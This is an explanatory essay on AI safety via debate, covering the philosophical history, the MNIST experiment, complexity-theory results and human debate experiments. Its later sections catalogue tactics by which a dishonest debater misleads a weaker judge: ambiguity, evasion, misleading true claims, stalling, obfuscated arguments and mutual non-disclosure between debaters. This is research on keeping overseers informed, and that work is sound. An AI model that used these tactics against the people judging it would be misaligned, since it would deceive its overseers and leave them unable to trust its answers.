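# Whether Truth Has an Advantage over Sophistry in Adversarial Argument

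## What it means for truth to have an advantage in argument

In adversarial argument, two advocates defend competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Courts and many public inquiries work this way. The procedure leads to true conclusions only if the advocate with the true answer has the easier task. The truth advantage is the extent to which the defender of the correct answer beats an equally skilled defender of an incorrect one. Sophistry threatens this advantage. It is argument that an advocate chooses because it persuades, whether or not it supports a true conclusion.

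Suppose a homeowner finds a long crack in a bedroom wall and asks two surveyors what caused it. One says that the foundations are moving and the house needs expensive work. The other says that the plaster has shrunk and filler will fix it. The owner knows nothing about buildings, and both surveyors are experienced and fluent. If the foundations are moving, the first surveyor can take the owner outside and point to the same crack running through the brickwork, which shrinking plaster does not cause. The second surveyor must then find another explanation for the cracked brick, and each one he offers gives the first surveyor something else to check. But the owner would like to believe the second surveyor, who can also say that old brick always has cracks, that the first surveyor's firm makes its money from foundations, and that he hates to see people pay for work they don't need.

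### Older answers

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether truth has an advantage in argument. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias recalls visiting patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuading them to accept medicine or surgery when his brother could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it. Socrates makes him concede that this holds only before a crowd, meaning people who know no medicine. Socrates concludes that a speaker without knowledge convinces the ignorant better than an expert does. But Gorgias compares a trained speaker with an untrained one, so his claim shows at most that rhetorical skill can outweigh knowledge. It doesn't show what would happen if the doctor had studied rhetoric too.

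In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle argued that truth has a natural advantage when speakers are equally skilled. He granted that rhetoric can argue either side of a question but denied that the facts support both sides equally well, and held that true and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He blamed judges' wrong decisions on the speakers, which makes sense only if the truth would have won with a competent advocate. But in the same chapter he acknowledged that some audiences cannot be instructed, and that judges in court, who are deciding other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the disputants instead of judging between them. He therefore wanted rules to protect truth's advantage, and approved of courts that forbid speakers to stray from the point.

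The best-known statement of the optimistic view is in Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" But Milton too admitted that truth at first looks less plausible than many errors to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom.

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He was answering Dr Johnson's opinion that persecution does truth no lasting harm, and he listed religious movements that persecutors had put down. People often cite the passage as the reply to Milton, but it is about persecution rather than open argument. Mill thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when nobody suppresses it. This advantage works over centuries, so it does not help a judge who must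 decide a case within days. Mill was more hopeful about open argument, though he thought the clash of opinions seldom improves committed partisans and instead benefits calm bystanders who hear both sides.

Many writers on AI now use terms that come from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Alexander, 2017) calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. Violence is a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for anyone. Alexander argued that moving documentaries are symmetric too. A health institute can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, a tobacco company can film an asbestos victim saved by tobacco-funded research, and both films will convince viewers if the film-makers are good. He claimed that debate is asymmetric only under ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable,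 intelligent and wise, and he doubted whether those conditions ever occur. He also had in mind two people who talk in good faith and hope to learn from each other, which is an easier case than advocates who want only to win before a third party.

### The debate game

That harder case became a research programme in 2018, when *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise advanced AI. The paper starts from a limit of training by human feedback, which requires people to demonstrate the behaviour they want or at least recognise it when they see it. For some tasks they can do neither. OpenAI's post of the same name (2018) gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large fleet of industrial robots. Under the proposal, a second AI system points out flaws in what the first one offers. Since an alleged flaw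 may itself be mistaken, the first system gets to answer, and so on, while a person listens, much as a jury listens to opposing expert witnesses.

In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be instructed, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, improving by competing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, the system can give its answer without holding the debate.

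Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali because it is warmer, and the judge begins to favor Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure before hearing about the passport and would have been wrong to stop there.

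A full comparison of holidays would cover beaches, prices, temperatures and much else, each with its own replies and counter-replies. Irving and colleagues picture all of this as a tree of possible arguments, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both agents choose their moves well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. This is also why an agent may not change its answer midway. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

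All of this depends on what the three researchers call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game, both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by switching alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such strategies, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safeguards.

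The game as intended doesn't require either agent to lie, because both may defend the same answer, unlike opposing counsel in a trial. Experimenters usually assign opposing sides anyway, because they want to see what happens when one agent does lie. The honest debater is then the one defending the correct answer, and the dishonest debater is the one defending an incorrect answer, regardless of what either believes.

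### The experiment with digit images

Irving and colleagues ran one formal test of their idea, without using language. They used small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Both players see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they uncover. One player names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns uncovering single pixels of the pen stroke until the judge has seen four or six. The judge, a neural network, awards the win to the player whose digit better fits those pixels.

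In this test, the debaters have access to material that the judge lacks. This information asymmetry stands in for the situation of real interest, in which the debaters reason better than the judge. The test is convenient because each image has a ground truth, an answer established independently of the debate, against which researchers can score the verdict.

The researchers trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. A search program with no learning chose the players' moves. At every move it tried 10,000 continuations against the judge itself to approximate the best possible play. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

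| Condition | Judge chooses among | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate, random pixels | ten digits | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar names no digit in advance | ten digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to one wrong digit | two digits | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The figures show the share of images on which the judge was right. The usual comparison, 59.4% to 88.9%, is between a choice among ten digits and a choice between two. When the judge chose among ten both times, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. That is still a clear gain, given that an adversary picked half the pixels. The 88.9% was also harder to reach than a choice between two might suggest, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Committing to a digit hurts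 the liar because the honest player then knows which digit to rule out.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond digits. The liar in this game can mislead only by choosing which pixels to uncover, since an uncovered pixel always shows what is really there, while human sophists can also assert things that are false. The liar's successes clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with the judge often taking a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players may uncover only parts of the pen stroke. An honest player could prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule forbids this.

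The researchers also played an informal version in which people argued in words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, make any claims they like about it, and may each reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must defend the dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Bob's story has to fit more and more of the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues report that lying is extremely difficult once the players know the game. OpenAI adds that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because detailed lies are hard to invent. They published no win rates for this version, so the evidence is anecdotal, but the example illustrates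 well how a refutation is supposed to work.

### Four premises behind the central claim

Alice beats Bob in the cat game because four things go right for her in turn. Each is a separate premise, and the central claim depends on all four.

Truth may have an advantage because a false answer depends on a flaw that an opponent can point out. If the total on a long bill is wrong, then some entry or some addition is wrong. The flaw is harder to locate when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, because each of ten considerations may be fair by itself while the conclusion drawn from them is too strong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point for being overstated. They have no such remedy for simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks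 plausible but the final outcome would almost never occur.

The second premise is that an opponent can find the flaw in a false argument with about as much effort as it took to make the argument. A flaw under the foundations is little use to the honest surveyor if he must dig up the garden to find it, while his rival can deny it in one sentence. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters must be roughly matched, since a much stronger one may lie in ways the other cannot refute. Self-play matches them by having a system debate itself. But finding the flaw can still be harder than making the argument, because the dishonest side may produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

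Third, the judge must recognise the flaw when an opponent points it out. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. A judge may keep believing one emotionally moving point even after the opponent has shown that another is misleading. But the judge must also reject false allegations of flaws, because the dishonest debater can make them too. If the judge accepts every alleged flaw, the honest side gains no advantage from pointing out real ones.

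The fourth premise is that the dispute ends in steps that the judge can settle correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics unknown to the judge. One debater names a particular lemma as the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute down to a single inference. The judge may still be able to check whether that inference follows without knowing the objects involved. The researchers expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are any good at checking logic with words they don't understand and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. A later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the same hope for AI debate, that any answer people rely on will trace back to something a person fully understood. One measurable warning sign that a dispute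 has not reached a step the judge can settle is that each new statement still swings the judge to the other side when the debate reaches its limit.

The claim requires all four premises to hold in the same dispute, so it is more fragile than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise held in 90% of disputes, independently of the others, all four would hold together in about 66%. The honest side would then win about 83% of all disputes if the judge did no better than a coin toss in the rest, and about 66% if the dishonest side won all of the rest. In practice, the premises are unlikely to fail independently, because a skilled liar will look for questions where at least one of them fails.

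### Four things that "advantage" can mean

People who say that truth has an advantage may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

People who say that truth has an advantage may mean that there is an honest strategy that no dishonest strategy can beat. Results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems, support this claim for idealised judges and debaters with unlimited computing power. But debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists, just as a chess position can be a forced win that no human player would find.

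The claim that truth has an advantage may mean that the honest debater wins without needing more time, computation or skill than the liar. This reading is closer to the wording of the central claim, which is about what is harder. It also matters more in practice, because training only approximates best play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to an equilibrium would also try to be honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

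A more modest claim is that the honest side wins more often before real judges. This win rate is specific to the debaters, judges, questions and rules involved, and it can be high for reasons unrelated to the merits of honesty. For example, people told to defend a falsehood in an experiment may do it half-heartedly, whereas an AI system trained to win might not.

The most ambitious claim is that the honest side's lead grows as both debaters become more skilled. To test it, researchers have to compare win rates between pairs of debaters at different skill levels. Anyone who plans to use debate on systems stronger than today's needs to know whether the claim is true, because an honest win rate of 60% among mediocre debaters could rise to 80% or fall to 50% among excellent ones.

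The digit experiment provides some evidence on the first two claims. Both players searched equally hard and approximated best play, and the honest player usually won, at least in a game of no more than six moves. The experiment provides less evidence about real judges, because its judge was a small network. The researchers reported only one level of search, so the results don't show whether the lead grows with skill.

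### What a win rate measures

Most experiments on debate report how often the judge was right. When there are two answers and the experimenter assigns the correct one to one debater and the wrong one to the other, the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins. Judge accuracy then equals the honest side's win rate, and 50% means that truth had no advantage. The equality fails when debaters choose their own answers, because both may defend the same one. Experimenters must also balance who speaks first. In the six-pixel digit game with commitment, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second.

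Truth can have an advantage in a debate even when the debate makes the judge less accurate. Suppose judges answer 65% of a set of questions correctly on their own and 60% after a debate. The honest side won more often than it lost, so truth had an advantage, but the judges would have done better without the debate. Testing whether debate helps judges therefore also requires measuring their accuracy without it.

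Researchers also use a baseline called consultancy, in which a single consultant, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, advises the judge unopposed. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes, and *d* the share of dishonest consultants whom the judge believes. If half the consultants are honest, the judge's accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2. A judge who believes everybody or nobody scores 50%. To do better, the judge must tell honest consultants from dishonest ones without hearing from an opponent. Mill thought few mental abilities were rarer than judging well between two sides when only one has an advocate.

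Comparing debate with consultancy shows how much the opponent contributes, but it does not settle the other two questions. If judges score 52% with a consultant, 60% after a debate and 65% alone, adding the second advocate raises their score by eight points, but they would do better still without hearing either advocate.

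## Why honesty wins under ideal play

If both debaters accept a rule that derives an answer from smaller claims, as addition derives a bill's total from its entries, a false answer must depend on a flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule an aggregator and assumes that everyone agrees on it before the debate starts. Under a strict aggregator, a claim is true only if every supporting claim is true. Under a majority aggregator, a statistical assumption might count as justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it.

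For questions with an agreed aggregator, it follows logically that a false answer depends on a flaw. But a flaw buried in a long argument doesn't help the honest debater until the judge sees it. If the debaters always know where the flaw is, they can show it to the judge with very little effort.

### Following a false claim down to a single step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are between 1 and 1,048,576 (2^20). The right answer is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026.

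Alice must now say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 for the lower half and 38,635 for the upper. Her two figures must add up to 82,026, because the judge can check the sum, so at least one must be wrong. Say she gives the correct figure for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper. Bob replies that the upper figure is false, and neither of them mentions the lower half again. Alice then splits the upper half in two, and again at least one of her figures must be wrong.

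Every round halves the range in dispute. After 19 rounds two numbers are left, say 1,000,001 and 1,000,002, and Alice is committed to the claim that one of them is prime. In the twentieth round she has to say which, and she picks 1,000,001. The judge tests this one number, finds that it equals 101 times 9,901, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge has done some addition and tested one number for primality to settle a question about a million numbers. An error of one prime was enough for Alice to lose. If she had told the truth at the start, she could have given true figures in every round, and the debate would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever half Bob disputed. The number of rounds also grows slowly with the size of the range, so a billion numbers need only 30.

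The same descent works for any calculation that proceeds in definite steps. Alice gives the result of a million-step calculation and its state at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains the error, and Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

Bob's task is much harder than the judge's. To know in the first round which figure is false, he needs the correct count for half a million numbers. If he guessed, he would have about a 50% chance of picking the right half in each round, and about a one in a million chance of following a single error through all 20 rounds.

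### What the judge can decide under perfect play

Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of what is practical to compute.

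Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may show the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find a divisor of a huge number between 1 and some other huge number, but anyone can check a proposed one by dividing. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that no reply by Bob defeats. Each further turn lets the judge settle questions that involve one more move or reply.

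If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include calculations whose number of steps doubles with every symbol added to the question. PSPACE also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if a description of its state stays short.

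The proof is only a few lines long because it relies on the standard theorem that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of alternating choices. The question becomes whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, until a polynomial-time check decides the winner. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the true answer is yes, Alice can always choose a move that keeps her winning, and if it is no, Bob can. A game of Go has this structure, which is why a novice who can only count the final score can still tell which of two masters won.

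Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit the answers people can get from debate.

For some calculations, the halfway state is too large for Alice to describe to the judge in full, and a vague description lets her cheat. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can count 5 in whichever half Bob disputes because "between" doesn't specify which half it belongs to.

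Bob can prevent this by cross-examination, questioning a separate copy of Alice that doesn't know which claim he will dispute. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, then disputes whichever claim the answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. With language models, the experimenter can easily create such a copy by running the same model again without the later messages.

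Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that it extends the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A question is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so no judge could read it. But Bob can ask any copy of Alice what is on any line, which forces her to keep to one version of the proof. He then needs to show the judge only the lines where that version fails.

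### What perfect play takes for granted

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In every round, Bob must know which part of a false claim is false, however much computation that takes.

The case for honesty under ideal play also assumes that the reward is zero-sum, so that one debater gains by exposing the other's errors. If the rules rewarded both debaters whenever both answers looked good, the two would do better by keeping quiet about each other's errors. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me."

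The judge must be right about the last step. Even a low error rate can let a lie win, because Alice decides where to put it. A judge who is right about 99.9% of a million elementary steps is wrong about a thousand of them, and if Alice can predict even one of those errors, she can put her lie there.

The rules of the descent also require a debater who denies a claim to say which part of it is false, and they require the exchange to continue until one elementary step is left.

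Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that real AI systems will meet such conditions. They argue that debate needs two systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They therefore ask whether a judge could use a single adviser, as in consultancy, but with a carefully designed interrogation.

Truth has an advantage when a question has an exact mathematical definition. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a polynomial-time judge can verify any PSPACE claim by questioning one untrusted adviser. His method fails when the calculation has to consult something that nobody can write down as a formula, such as human judgement, so theorists added a second debater. Chen and colleagues show that one adviser is still enough when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. A liar then has to falsify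 many judgements, and the judge can catch the lie by spot checks.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

Unlimited computing power is the least realistic of these assumptions. Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need exponential computation to win, so it remained possible that the liar would have the advantage when both debaters had limited computing power.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed rules for debate under which the honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the rules limit the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If answering the question directly takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T. For a calculation of a million steps, the logarithm is about 20, so the honest debater does perhaps a few dozen times as much work as answering directly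 would take. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the calculation is.

One simple set of rules uses cross-examination. Alice carries out the agreed instructions and writes down every step. Bob carries out the same instructions, so he can find an error by comparing her record with his own. He names a step where her record is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

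Real instructions often call for judgements on which people disagree. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion, so Alice states the probability that a person would call it flawed, such as 75%. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

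The rules also prevent a liar from choosing the outcomes of chance events, a problem for which Irving and colleagues had no remedy. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remaining fraction to determine the outcome, so neither can control it alone.

When human judgements are uncertain, the guarantee is weaker. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, though the judge can improve those odds by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The more sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement, the more judgements are needed. If a shift of one percentage point in people's judgements can shift the probability of the final answer by up to K points, the number needed grows with the square of K.

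Under the published rules, the judge collects a fixed but very large number of judgements of the disputed step. The number is 192 × (150K)² × log 100, or about 20 million when K is 1. Theorists seldom try to make such constants small, but nobody could run these rules as written with human raters.

Li and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with the majority aggregator. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her assumption when at most half do, she is misreporting at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random one of the papers she counts as support and have at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one, so a few picks will probably expose her. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misreported paper would overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50. Later proposals, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator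 Debate* (2025), therefore require arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small errors.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to write out their reasoning so that a person with enough time and care could check all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind documents such as long legal contracts, where a person could judge any passage but nobody has time to judge them all. Their theorem does not cover an AI system's answer if nobody could set out in checkable steps how the system reached it. Where the theorem does not apply, a liar may be able to quickly produce an obfuscated argument that the honest debater would need exponential time to refute.

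The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step, since the rules require them to work from these predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, rather than just divided.

### How little the judge has to read

In the prime example, the judge followed 20 rounds of figures. A judge can read even less by letting the debaters do more of the writing. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a question as the number of bits (single zeros or ones) the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

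Suppose a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates computes the answer, and each gate takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit number and three bits of Alice's record (the gate's output and its two inputs), for a total of 23 bits from a transcript of more than a million. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

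The paper's main theorem extends this to everything debate can decide. Any question in PSPACE needs a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. The converse also holds, with the qualification that the judge may use a prepared crib sheet for each length of question.

There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on those before, has at most 2^*q* possible places to look. If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge therefore has to read at least about 20. Even choosing places at random and accepting an error rate of one in three saves at most about three bits.

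The amount the judge must read grows very slowly as the problem gets harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit question takes around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity, but 20 is the minimum. By their formula, a problem that needs a circuit of a trillion gates could take up to 43.

The count's meaning for human judges is less clear. Most of the bits the judge reads give the address of the disputed step, and the paper treats the step itself as a trivial piece of logic, but deciding whether a study has a serious flaw could take an expert an afternoon. The paper also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and lists as an open problem whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' power is limited.

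### Winning with nothing but true facts

Kovařík and Carey studied debate under less favourable rules. In their feature debates, the answer depends on a list of separate facts about the world. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each, and they reveal only true ones because the judge could check and punish a false one. The judge draws the right conclusion from each fact but hears only N facts from each side. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and win, but with even one more, the judge can end up completely wrong.

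Suppose a boiler is safe only if all ten of its welds are sound, and all ten are. The judge initially gives each weld an independent one-half chance of being sound, and will hear six facts from each side. An inspector defending the boiler proves that six welds are sound, while her opponent presents irrelevant facts about the paint. Four welds remain unproven, so the judge puts the chance that the boiler is safe at one in 16. With nine facts from each side, the chance would still be only one half. The inspector needs ten facts to prove the boiler safe, because her opponent can withhold everything that would help her.

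This case violates the assumption that a debater who denies a claim must say which part is false. Under the rules of the descent, the inspector would claim that all ten welds are sound, and her opponent would have to name a bad one. The judge would look at that weld and the debate would end. Kovařík and Carey left such broad claims out of their model for simplicity, though they consider them critical to the success of debate.

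Their judge also naively treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent could have won at once by pointing to a bad weld, and would take the opponent's silence as evidence that there wasn't one. That inference is sound only if the opponent is competent and would know about a bad weld.

In another of their cases, the opponent uses his turns to stall. He reveals that the manufacturer had recalled the pressure gauge used to test the boiler. Only one gauge in a thousand is recalled, so the judge had hardly considered the possibility, and his confidence that the boiler is safe collapses. The inspector replies that a technician had repaired this gauge before the test. The judge had also put the chance of that at one in a thousand, so without the reply he would have stayed 99.9% sure that the test was worthless. The reply restores his earlier opinion,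 but the inspector has used a turn that she needed for the welds.

The opponent can repeat the trick with other unlikely problems that have equally unlikely fixes. Kovařík and Carey also describe a worse version, in which she needs several facts, and so several turns, to explain away a problem he raised in one. If he speaks last, he can raise a problem that she has no chance to answer.

Stalling breaks the assumption that the exchange continues until the only step left is one the judge can settle. This judge reasons correctly from what he has heard but stops listening too soon. More time would help only if the opponent ran out of problems to raise before the time ended. The 2018 rule against switching arguments offers better protection, because an opponent who dropped the gauge to raise another problem would concede the debate.

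Kovařík and Carey also model questions in which each fact is an independent piece of evidence, and these cast further doubt on the premise that a false answer depends on a flaw. Suppose that 20 facts each double the odds in favour of the true answer, and five facts each multiply the odds against it by four. An initially undecided judge who heard all 25 would favour the truth by 1,024 to 1, but one who heard only the best five from each side would favour the falsehood by 32 to 1. The dishonest debater has made no false statements, so the honest one has none to expose. She could instead claim that the evidence as a whole favours her and challenge him to dispute any item in the total. But this works only if the judge accepts a rule for combining the evidence, and for many questions people have no such rule.

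Experimenters can detect some of these failures by running the same debate twice with the order of speakers reversed. If the judge is 80% confident in an answer under one order and 30% confident under the other, at least one verdict is off by 25 points or more. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large gap as a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. A small gap is less informative, because in the boiler case the judge arrives at one in 16 whoever speaks first.

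## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows in every round which of Alice's two figures is wrong. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people play debates of this kind and found that the honest debater often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong, even when he is rightly certain that the argument is wrong.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

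*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019 to learn how a layperson can get correct answers from an expert. A physicist whose pay depends on how good his answers look to a layperson has little reason to get them right, and training an AI system on lay ratings would create the same problem.

The team took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably and that attentive judges often got wrong. They dropped a question about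 slinkies because none of the debaters could explain the behaviour shown in videos.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

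The team then set a stricter target, which was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They wanted rules that put the dishonest side at a clear and systematic disadvantage, not just a small statistical one, and they changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. Neither this report nor its sequel gives win rates, so the evidence consists of the researchers' descriptions and some sample debates.

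### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

Evasion was the simplest tactic. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, then asked a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their best points.

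The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater may concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the only topic of the next round, so debaters can no longer change the subject. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose that objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

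This structure also made ambiguity a more effective tactic, because debaters had so few characters that they had to use phrases with several possible meanings. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that the water in the ice puzzle will spill over. She says that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, and that if its displacement increases, the water spills. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, her first claim is true, because the ice settles lower, but her second is false, because the ice is only filling room that the air took up before. If it means the ice and the air together, the second claim is true and the first is false. Alice waits to see which claim Bob attacks, then picks the meaning that makes it true.

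Bob could explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably within the character limit. They therefore added cross-examination, which lets Bob ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of Alice as she was when she wrote the phrase. If she usually answers that she meant only the ice, he attacks the second claim, and if she usually answers that she meant both, he attacks the first. Varying her answers doesn't help her either, because he may ask roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes.

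Human debaters can't be copied, so the team looked for substitutes. One was to let the debaters return to the original statement whenever an answer surprises the opponent, clarify its meaning and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. Another was to have a teammate who has read the debate only up to the original statement answer the question. The team also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium under the rule, because each debater wants to be predictable to some copies of itself and unpredictable to others.

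A dishonest debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. For example, Alice can say that the bubble takes up room under the water and that water flows into that room when the bubble bursts. These claims suggest that the water level falls, but they leave out that the ice then settles lower and pushes the same amount of water back up. Bob has no false claim to attack. The remedy was to add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. Bob can choose that question for the next round and argue there that Alice's facts don't support her answer.

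Another tactic was to stall by returning to the same pointless question. The researchers therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained why this favours honesty. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to steer towards it and regain them when he wins, whereas a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without reaching a mistake.

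The rules also had to let debaters express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, Alice loses about 260 times as much when the claim is false as she gains when it is true, so Bob scores higher on average.

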